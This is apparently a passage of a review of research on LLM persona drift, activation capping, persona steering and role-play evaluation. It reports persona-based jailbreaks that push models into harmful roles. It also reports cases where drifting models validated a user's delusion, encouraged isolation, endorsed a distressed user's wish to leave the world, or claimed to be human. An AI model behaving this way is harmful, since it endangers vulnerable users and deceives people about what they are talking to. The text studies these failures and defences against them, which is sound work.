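An assistant's style can also shift when it talks to another model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found that in 20-turn debates, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn towards its partners' styles. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90 percent of the conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude into symbolic messages, even though neither copy had been assigned a mystical character.

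Distance from the assistant's character makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't determine them. Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one turn, then made a harmful request. The first reply's distance from the assistant correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and models near the assistant end very rarely gave any. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

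### Activation capping

To keep a model near its default persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

where h is the activations at one layer and τ is the minimum. If h · v is at least τ, the second factor is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the rule adds exactly enough of v to raise it to τ.

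For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. Activations of (4, 2) have a position of 4, so the rule doesn't change them. Activations of (2, 1) have a position of 2, which is 1 below τ, so the rule adds v once, giving (2.6, 1.8), which has a position of 3. Ordinary steering would have added the same amount in both cases.

Capping a single layer wasn't enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, from the middle of the network onwards. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of replies, which they say is about where the average assistant reply lies. The 25th percentile seems low for a character at the top of the axis, so they may be counting percentiles from the assistant end.

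The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Each told the model to be someone who would go along with a harmful request, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the requests were sent without a jailbreak. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama. Overall performance on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, did not fall.

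A 60 percent reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and τ using the jailbreaks and benchmarks they tested on, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new ones.

These prompts assign a harmful persona from the start, so they don't test whether capping prevents drift. The evidence on drift comes from a handful of replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, it promised to stay forever with a user who was cutting off everyone else. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen was more measured about consciousness, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the user's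 distress.

The capped replies are closer to what Askell and Carlsmith ask for in *Claude's Constitution*, which is that Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. But the replays reused the user's original messages, so they can't show how the user would have responded to a capped model.

None of the four benchmarks measures role-play either. A cap that keeps a model close to characters such as consultants and reviewers could easily make it worse at playing a bard. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. A developer could switch the cap off whenever a prompt assigns a character, but these jailbreaks also assign a character, so the cap would be off for them too.

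The three models were also smaller than frontier models, and none of them reasoned before replying. Lu and colleagues say the method needs testing on the kinds of models most people use.

### Steering three attention heads

Capping changes the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that steering there can also amplify information unrelated to the persona, which makes the text less coherent. They looked for where a persona first enters the stream.

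For each of six traits, such as humorous, sycophantic and evil, Izawa and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations of ordinary replies from those of replies with the trait. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, they scored each attention head by how much it contributed to the trait's direction. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads scored highly for all six traits. The researchers call these style modulation heads.

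Switching off these heads in Qwen sharply reduced the traits specified in a system prompt, while the text stayed coherent. Switching off random heads did not have this effect.

They then steered at different places in the network and compared how strongly the trait appeared while coherence stayed at 80 or above out of 100. Steering only the style modulation heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 tests. For example, steering these heads to make Qwen humorous gave a trait score of 61, compared with 18 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. Three of the four exceptions came from making Llama more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to invent facts.

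Izawa and colleagues also found that common checks for side effects can miss damage. Except when they steered for hallucination, scores on the general knowledge test MMLU changed by less than 0.5 percent, even when the model's text had become incoherent. A steady score on a similar test is therefore weak evidence that a capped model still converses well. Lu and colleagues' replayed conversations are more reassuring, though there are few of them.

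Capping only a few heads might have fewer side effects than capping whole layers, but Izawa and colleagues steered individual traits, not the Assistant Axis. In two larger models, they found the relevant heads spread across several layers, so a frontier model may not have just three heads to adjust.

### Personal questions after hours of coding

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, whereas a coding agent may work for hours. *ContextEcho* collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors, with up to 2,484 user messages each. The researchers copied a session at various points, asked each copy a personal question and then discarded the copy, so the questions couldn't affect the session or one another.

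A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default assistant. As a control, the same model answered after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. The drift score is

drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

The main questions were about the model and its work, such as its favourite programming language. One model said it didn't have preferences when asked after filler text, but chose Python when asked after a coding session.

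Of the 23 models tested on one session of 1,242 user messages, 17 drifted by at least 0.3 points. When asked who or what they were, the models showed almost no drift, so they still identified themselves as assistants.

The drift also appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by 0.68 points after a single agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 by the same amount after 25. Across all 57 sessions, drift declined slightly over time. Compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation so far, neither removed the drift nor made it worse. Sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the original one. This looks more like a quick reaction to the surrounding text than a slow loss of character, similar to Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message.

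This definition of drift is debatable. A developer may be happy for its assistant to say it likes Python, but the judge would give that answer a low score. The scale may also explain why Claude Opus 4.1 seemed not to drift, which *ContextEcho* presents as an important open question. The model scored only 0.88 after filler, so it already expressed preferences and its score could not fall much further.

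The researchers also tested whether the models could follow an instruction to output only a single shell command. The table shows the four Claude models.

| Model | Drift in personal answers | Drop in format compliance | Length of reply compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 53 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20 points | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 38 points | 7.5 times |
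| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 18 points | 7.9 times |

Haiku drifted the most and broke the format most often, but its replies grew the least. Opus showed no drift in its personal answers, yet its replies grew the most. A long session evidently changes several things at once, and persona drift alone is a poor explanation for them.

Many models also read a session that Claude had written, so they may have been copying Claude's manner. *ContextEcho* did not test whether all 23 models drift in sessions of their own.

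Newer models vary just as much. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. The size of the effect also depends on which model does the scoring. Across five judges, Claude Sonnet 5's average for the whole collection ranged from −0.12 to 0.17.

*ContextEcho* also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. The model's activations moved towards the assistant, but its score from the judge fell by 0.24 points. This was simple steering at one layer, which is weaker than capping activations at eight layers, so it doesn't test Lu and colleagues' method. The result does suggest that a monitor measuring only the axis could miss some changes in how an assistant talks.

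### A reminder and its placebo

The researchers then tried to restore the assistant with a short exchange of about 78 tokens. They first reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. Next they gave it a format instruction, with an example in which the model answered a request to list files with the command "ls". They followed each message with a scripted acknowledgment.

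This raised nearly every model's persona score almost to the maximum. To test whether it also helped with formats it hadn't demonstrated, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 four tasks with strict formats after 20 coding sessions. One was to write ten given words backwards, in capitals, on separate lines. Software, rather than a judge, marked the answers.

The reminder was compared with a placebo that had the same four-message structure but didn't mention a persona. The placebo asked for bare unit conversions and gave an example in which two kilometres became "2000". The persona scores in the table come from a separate test of the same model.

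| Text inserted after the session | Persona score (0 to 3) | Strict formats followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 | 82.1% |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 | 89.4% |
| Persona reminder and format example | 2.91 | 90.2% |

The reminder improved format compliance by 8.1 points and the placebo by 7.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any short exchange with a tidy answer seems to have been enough to produce the gain, so the gain isn't evidence that the model recovered its persona.

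Drift may not have caused the failures, because no model was given the format tests without a coding session first. Most of the errors were correct answers that Claude had wrapped in code formatting, which is unsurprising after hours of programming.

An earlier test separated the two parts of the reminder. The identity message alone restored the persona score, but only about 30 percent of replies followed the shell-command format. With the example alone, about 95 percent did, but the persona score stayed as low as before. A developer who measures only format could therefore wrongly conclude that a reminder had restored the assistant's persona.

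The content of the reminder clearly mattered for the personal questions, where it scored 0.91 points higher than the placebo. But the reminder tells the model that it has no preferences, and the test then asks about its favourite language, so a model could earn full marks just by following its latest instructions. A change in traits that the reminder doesn't mention, such as patience or willingness to disagree, would be better evidence that it restores a whole character.

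The effect on persona scores lasted for about 100 further messages, while the gain in format compliance shrank from 12.9 points to 3.3. But the reminder was no better than a simpler method, which scored 2.99 by stating the same instructions before the session and again just before the question, without an example.

Other claims about persona reminders need the same kind of control. Leins and colleagues had no placebo in their experiments with simulated students, but repeating the whole profile worked better than referring back to it, which suggests that the reminder's content mattered there too.

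### Falling back to the assistant

The default persona can also return when a developer doesn't want it. In the incident with the personal agent Paul, the model still had access to its conversations as Paul but started to speak as Claude. Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion. In his terms, an identity is "represented" if the conversation contains information about it, and "enacted" if the model speaks as that identity in the first person.

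In a session that Fraile Navarro recorded, the fault removed Paul's profile and related instructions from the system prompt on the second turn but left all 21 earlier messages in place. The prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478.

He put 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated heartbeat messages before a human's hello. In sessions without the profile, more heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate but changed how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half the agents replied only with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. After 15, none did, and the agents were more likely to explain that the message was for Paul.

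Resending the profile restored the Paul character in all 25 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five where the agent had just dropped the character in the same conversation. Telling the agent that it was already talking to the user on Discord was much less reliable, restoring normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. Some agents treated the correction as part of somebody else's conversation.

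The change can also go unnoticed. When the greeting left out Paul's name, all ten agents without the profile answered normally. All ten said they were Claude when asked directly. The old message software also hid the problem by deleting the nothing-to-report code. Nine of the 37 failed replies would have disappeared completely, and the user would have received nothing.

Fraile Navarro didn't examine the model's activations, so "represented" here means only that Paul's name and history were in the text. The model may or may not have had an internal representation of Paul as a possible speaker. Building role vectors like Lu and colleagues' for a persona in an open-weight model could help answer this question.

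The practical lesson is to send the profile on every turn, as the affected software now does by default. Developers could also check long-running agents the way *ContextEcho* does, by copying the session and asking the copy who it is, so that the question doesn't affect the original agent.

### When an assistant has to step out of a persona

Staying in character can conflict with honesty if someone wants to know what they are talking to. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone. The rule covers only sincere assertions, so Claude can still play a wizard who claims to be 2,000 years old.

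In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes a more specific rule from the constitution, that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when it is playing an AI persona with another name. A company can therefore call its assistant Paul, but Paul can't claim to be human to a user who sincerely asks.

The difficult part is judging whether the user is sincere. If a player in a fantasy game calls the wizard a robot, the wizard can laugh it off. But if someone who has confided in a companion character for weeks asks whether they are talking to a real person, the character should say no. The words could be identical in both cases, so the model has to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

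OpenAI applies its chain of command to instructions about personas too. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which they describe as also setting default behaviour for honesty, personality and style. A question about whether a persona is human involves all of these, so testing honesty and role-play separately could miss a model that handles each well but fails when they are combined.

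In their steering experiments, Lu and colleagues gave models ordinary professional roles and asked questions such as "Where did you come from?" Qwen, playing an economist, normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When steered the same way as a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. A model that has moved too far from its default persona may therefore give a false answer to the question that Anthropic's rule covers.

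A model can be honest about what it is without completely dropping its persona. Fraile Navarro asked the 17 agents that still had Paul's profile who he was talking to, and all of them answered as Paul and also mentioned the underlying model.

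## How far the fidelity scores can be trusted

In *ANIMASK*, the character Isolde Varne scored 100 for her traits in interviews, yet backed down when her profile called for force. Researchers who ran only the interviews would have called the portrayal a success. Scores from questionnaires, LLM judges and benchmarks built on famous characters can also mislead, because they can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the character.

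### Retaking a personality test

A character who takes the same personality questionnaire twice should get about the same result. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* found that reordering the questions alone can shift the scores considerably. Larger models were only a little more stable, and those with more than 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Reasoning before answering, or having the conversation history in the input, could make the scores less stable. In studies of persona drift, a noisier score late in a conversation can therefore look like a change in the character.

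*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reduces the noise by repeating measurements. The persona answers 18 questions about six facets of personality five times, in different orders, and its score for each facet is the median. The persona then chooses what to do in a set of scenarios and answers 18 open questions, and an LLM judge rates the answers three times. The consistency measure is the correlation between the six questionnaire scores and the six scores from each of the other tests.

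With only six facets, even a correlation of 0.7 could easily arise by chance. The method also compares the persona only with itself, so a Sauron who describes himself as kind, chooses the kind option and writes kind answers would score very well.

A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to behaviour. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave 100 personas a 44-item questionnaire before and after 11 life events. In all eight models tested, the changes measured immediately after an event correlated with those measured after further conversation, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.71. The questionnaire therefore detected real changes in how the models answer, but these correlations don't show whether the same changes appeared in the characters' decisions.

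### Taking away the famous name

A model that knows the *Harry Potter* books may play Harry well without relying much on his profile. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) tested how much the name contributes by replacing it with a neutral placeholder throughout the prompt. Harry became an anonymous character whose friends were still called Ron and Hermione. The researchers put the name back into the replies before scoring them, so its absence could not affect the evaluator.

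The table shows the average scores for character consistency on the Chinese benchmark CharacterEval, where the maximum is 5.

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.79 |

Only GPT-4o's average fell significantly. Most of the drop was in the score for the character's behaviour, which fell from 2.84 to 2.61, while the knowledge scores barely changed. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, an LLM judge preferred the replies written with the name more often than those written without it.

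Peng and Chen conclude that memory may have inflated earlier results. The differences on CharacterEval are too small to discredit those results, but the method probably understates the role of memory. In one example, Professor McGonagall asks the character about provoking Harry Potter during a flying lesson. A model that has learned the books hardly needs the name to identify the character as Malfoy. Peng and Chen acknowledge that nicknames, other characters and well-known traits can all reveal the character's identity.

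Invented characters avoid this problem. Jun and colleagues found that models played them about as well as famous ones, so fame may matter less than benchmark designers fear, at least when the profile is detailed. Fame should matter more in tests such as RoleRef's factual conflicts, where the model has to recall the story to detect the mistake.

Peng and Chen also tried to compensate for the missing name by adding a four-letter personality type, such as INTJ, and an explanation of the letters. GPT-4o's character consistency score rose from 2.80 to between 2.88 and 2.98, depending on where the type came from. Gemini's score rose by at most 0.04, and Llama's fell by about 0.01. Types generated by the model helped about as much as types chosen by fans on a website. A self-generated type adds no new facts about the character, so the improvement may come from emphasizing personality.

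Two psychology graduate students who knew the books also compared Gemini's replies for five *Harry Potter* characters. They favoured the versions with a personality type, but agreed only modestly with each other (kappas of 0.31 and 0.42 on the two tasks).

### What a single judge score hides

An LLM judge often gives a reply a single fidelity score, and a pleasant, fluent reply can score high even if the character would never say it. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* calls this "holistic appraisal hallucination". The scores also changed with the judge model, the rating scale (five-point or seven-point), and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

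The proposed remedy is a method called PRISM, unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name. It scores three aspects of a reply separately. Task framing is what the reply sets out to do, such as comforting someone or solving their problem. Interpersonal stance is how the speaker relates to the other person. Linguistic style is how the speaker phrases things.

For each aspect, the judge chooses between three labels written for the persona. For the stance of a very agreeable character, they are roughly:

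- **A:** warm and accommodating
- **B:** mixed, or too bland to tell
- **C:** blunt and unaccommodating

PRISM doesn't use the judge's written verdict. It takes the log-score s that the model assigns to each label and converts it into a share of the total:

q(A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))].

The final score is the average of q(A) over the three aspects. Suppose a reply's log-scores for stance are −1, −2 and −3, which give q(A) = 0.67. If the same reply gets 0.92 for task framing and 0.21 for style, its average is 0.60. That average looks mediocre, but the separate scores show that the reply fits the character in stance and task framing and falls short mainly in style.

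To test the method, the researchers took replies written to express a known trait and paired them with the wrong trait. The easy mismatches used the opposite trait, while the hard ones used a different trait, such as extraversion in place of agreeableness, so the reply still suited the conversation. The table shows percentages for the hard set.

| Judge and method | Match scored above a mismatch, ties counting half | Match scored above every mismatch |
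|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, single score | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1, PRISM | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, single score | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4, single score with step-by-step reasoning | 79.1 | 46.6 |

The last column favors PRISM because it counts ties as failures, and a method that calculates probabilities produces almost no ties, while a judge with a five-point scale produces many. In the easy set, where each match has one mismatch, the published figures imply that Llama's single scores tied in about 31 percent of cases. The middle column is a fairer measure, and there Qwen2.5 with PRISM is only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, which is still a good result for an older open-weight model.

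PRISM is better at comparing replies to the same message than at comparing replies from different conversations. On a third dataset, Mistral ranked all the replies together less accurately with PRISM than with single scores and step-by-step reasoning (78.9 versus 83.9). Studies of drift need to compare replies to different messages, so a method that better chooses between two replies to the same message may not help them much.

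Developers also need access to the judge's internal probabilities, which makes PRISM most practical with open-weight models. None of the three aspects covers knowledge, so a model playing Harry Potter could do well on all three even if it accepted a user's false claim that Harry had been in Hufflepuff and warmly thanked them for remembering.

### Traits that only show when someone asks

Knowledge and many other parts of a persona appear in only a few replies. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CharacterBench*, built a broad benchmark around this problem. It has 22,859 samples scored by people and covers 3,956 characters, including celebrities, fictional characters and ordinary people. The 11 dimensions fall into six groups:

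| Aspect | Dimensions | Appears in every reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Consistency with the earlier conversation | No |
| Knowledge | Accuracy about the character's life; respect for the limits of the character's world | No |
| Persona | Attributes, such as opinions; behaviour, such as manner of speaking | No |
| Emotion | Managing the character's own feelings; responding to the user's | No |
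| Morality | Staying moral when the user is toxic; staying moral when the profile is toxic | Yes |
| Believability | Human-likeness; engagement | Yes |

A model playing a character from seventeenth-century England could chat about the weather for an hour without revealing whether the character knows what a computer is. If a judge rated every one of those replies for respecting the limits of the character's knowledge, the model would get full marks even though the conversation never tested those limits.

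Zhou and colleagues therefore write questions to bring out the dimensions that appear only occasionally. They build the next message around a detail from the profile or the conversation, for example by asking the seventeenth-century character whether he is familiar with computers. To test what a model knows about a celebrity, they put a short description in the prompt and ask about facts from a longer description that they leave out. In some tests of behaviour, they replace the character's usual manner in the profile with one of 130 new descriptions. A model that relies on its memory of the character, or on its own habits, should do badly on these tests.

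The morality scores conflict with fidelity for some characters. One of them is higher when a character stays moral, even if the profile describes somebody vicious, so a convincing Joffrey would lose points. A developer may want both morality and fidelity, but an average over all 11 dimensions would hide a trade-off between them.

Targeted questions also give the model a hint. Asking a character for his opinion of sacrifice points the model to his profile, so his answer can't show whether that opinion would affect what he does when nobody has brought up the subject.

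### Ordering dinner as a vegan

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests traits without mentioning them in the task. A model receives a complete profile with hundreds of details, then does an everyday errand in which one of those details should matter. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, and the researchers tested 20 model configurations.

In one scenario, the profile describes a vegan and the errand is to choose food. It comes in four versions:

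- **Survey:** The model answers three questions, each with two plant-based dishes and two meat dishes.
- **Chat:** The model asks an assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant keeps suggesting animal products, such as "just one salmon night".
- **Website:** The model orders from a restaurant's site.
- **Desktop app:** The model orders through an app by looking at the screen and using its controls.

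A model playing a vegan passes the survey only if all three of its choices are vegan, which would happen 12.5 percent of the time with random guessing. In the website and app versions, software checks the order itself, so a model that puts beef in the shopping cart fails however well it explains the choice. The think-act matching in *Beyond One World*, by contrast, compares only wording.

Software with fixed rules runs about four fifths of the benchmark's checks, and an LLM judge does the rest. The table lists six of the models and the percentage of tasks in which each one passed every check.

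| Model | Survey | Chat | Website | Desktop app | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.3 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.7 | 46.9 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7 | 42.0 | 44.3 | Not tested | 50.5 |

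The best models act on their profiles most of the time, even though nothing in the task points to the relevant trait. Chat was the hardest setting for 15 of the 20 configurations, probably because the other speaker pushes against the persona. The median pass rate for food preferences fell from 81 percent in surveys to 49 percent in chats, while values and attitudes to risk held up much better.

These columns contain different tasks, so Huang and colleagues also compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that exist in all four versions. GPT-6 Astra scored equally well in surveys and chats, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna scored 16 points lower in chats. The contradiction seems to lower scores mainly for the weaker models.

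Models sometimes passed a scenario in one setting and failed it in another. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 scenarios as surveys but failed 37 of them in the desktop app. Astra passed 119 as surveys and failed 17 of them in the app. Astra passed between 80 and 89 percent of the scenarios in each setting, but only 64 percent in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 38 percent in all four.

Some of that loss comes simply from requiring Astra to pass in all four settings. If its results in the four settings were independent, it would pass all of them only 52 percent of the time. The real figure is higher, so a pass in one setting is some evidence of how Astra will do in the others.

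Some of the disagreement between settings may also be due to chance. Huang and colleagues ran every task three times with two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The overall pass rates barely changed, but individual results did. In chats, about 22 percent of Sol's tasks changed outcome between two runs (a kappa of only 0.46), while 19 percent of Astra's matched scenarios had different outcomes in the survey and the chat. An average over hundreds of tasks is therefore fairly dependable, but a single failure is weak evidence that a model says one thing in a survey and does another in a chat.

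Results in the desktop app were more repeatable, with a kappa of 0.73 for Sol. But a model can fail there by clicking on the wrong dish, which has nothing to do with its persona. It can also pass because it would have ordered the chickpea curry even without a vegan profile. Removing the trait and running the errand again, as *ANIMASK* did with its story characters, would separate these cases.

Tasks that test three traits at once seem much harder than those that test one. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72 percent of the single-trait tasks and 41 percent of the three-trait tasks. Huang and colleagues first attribute such drops to the difficulty of tracking several traits at once, but they later caution that their data can't establish this. Their caution is justified, because a model that kept each of three traits 72 percent of the time, independently of the others, would keep all three only 37 percent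 of the time, slightly less often than Luna did.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the persona is for. A game studio may care most about a character's voice, while a company testing a shop with simulated customers needs to know what they would buy.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Large differences in how characters describe themselves | Whether they act that way; small changes that reordering the questions could also cause |
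| Factual questions | Forgotten facts, and knowledge the character shouldn't have | Temperament and manner |
| Interrogation, as in the method of Kim and colleagues | Answers that conflict with one another or with public information | A consistent persona that doesn't match its profile, which the questioner never sees |
| Single score from an LLM judge | Obvious breaks of character in open conversation | Fluent replies that don't suit the character, and the reason for a low score |
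| Separate judge scores, as in PRISM | Whether the aim, the stance or the style is wrong | False statements about the character |
| Targeted questions, as in *CharacterBench* | Traits that ordinary conversation rarely brings out | Whether the trait has any effect when nobody asks about it |
| Anonymous characters | How much a score depends on a famous name | Recognition from other clues |
| Checks on actions, as in *AgentPersonaBench* | Whether choices fit the profile | Voice and motives; whether a wrong choice was only a misclick |
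| Removing the persona, as in *ANIMASK* | Whether the persona changed a decision | Its influence on earlier events that led to the decision |
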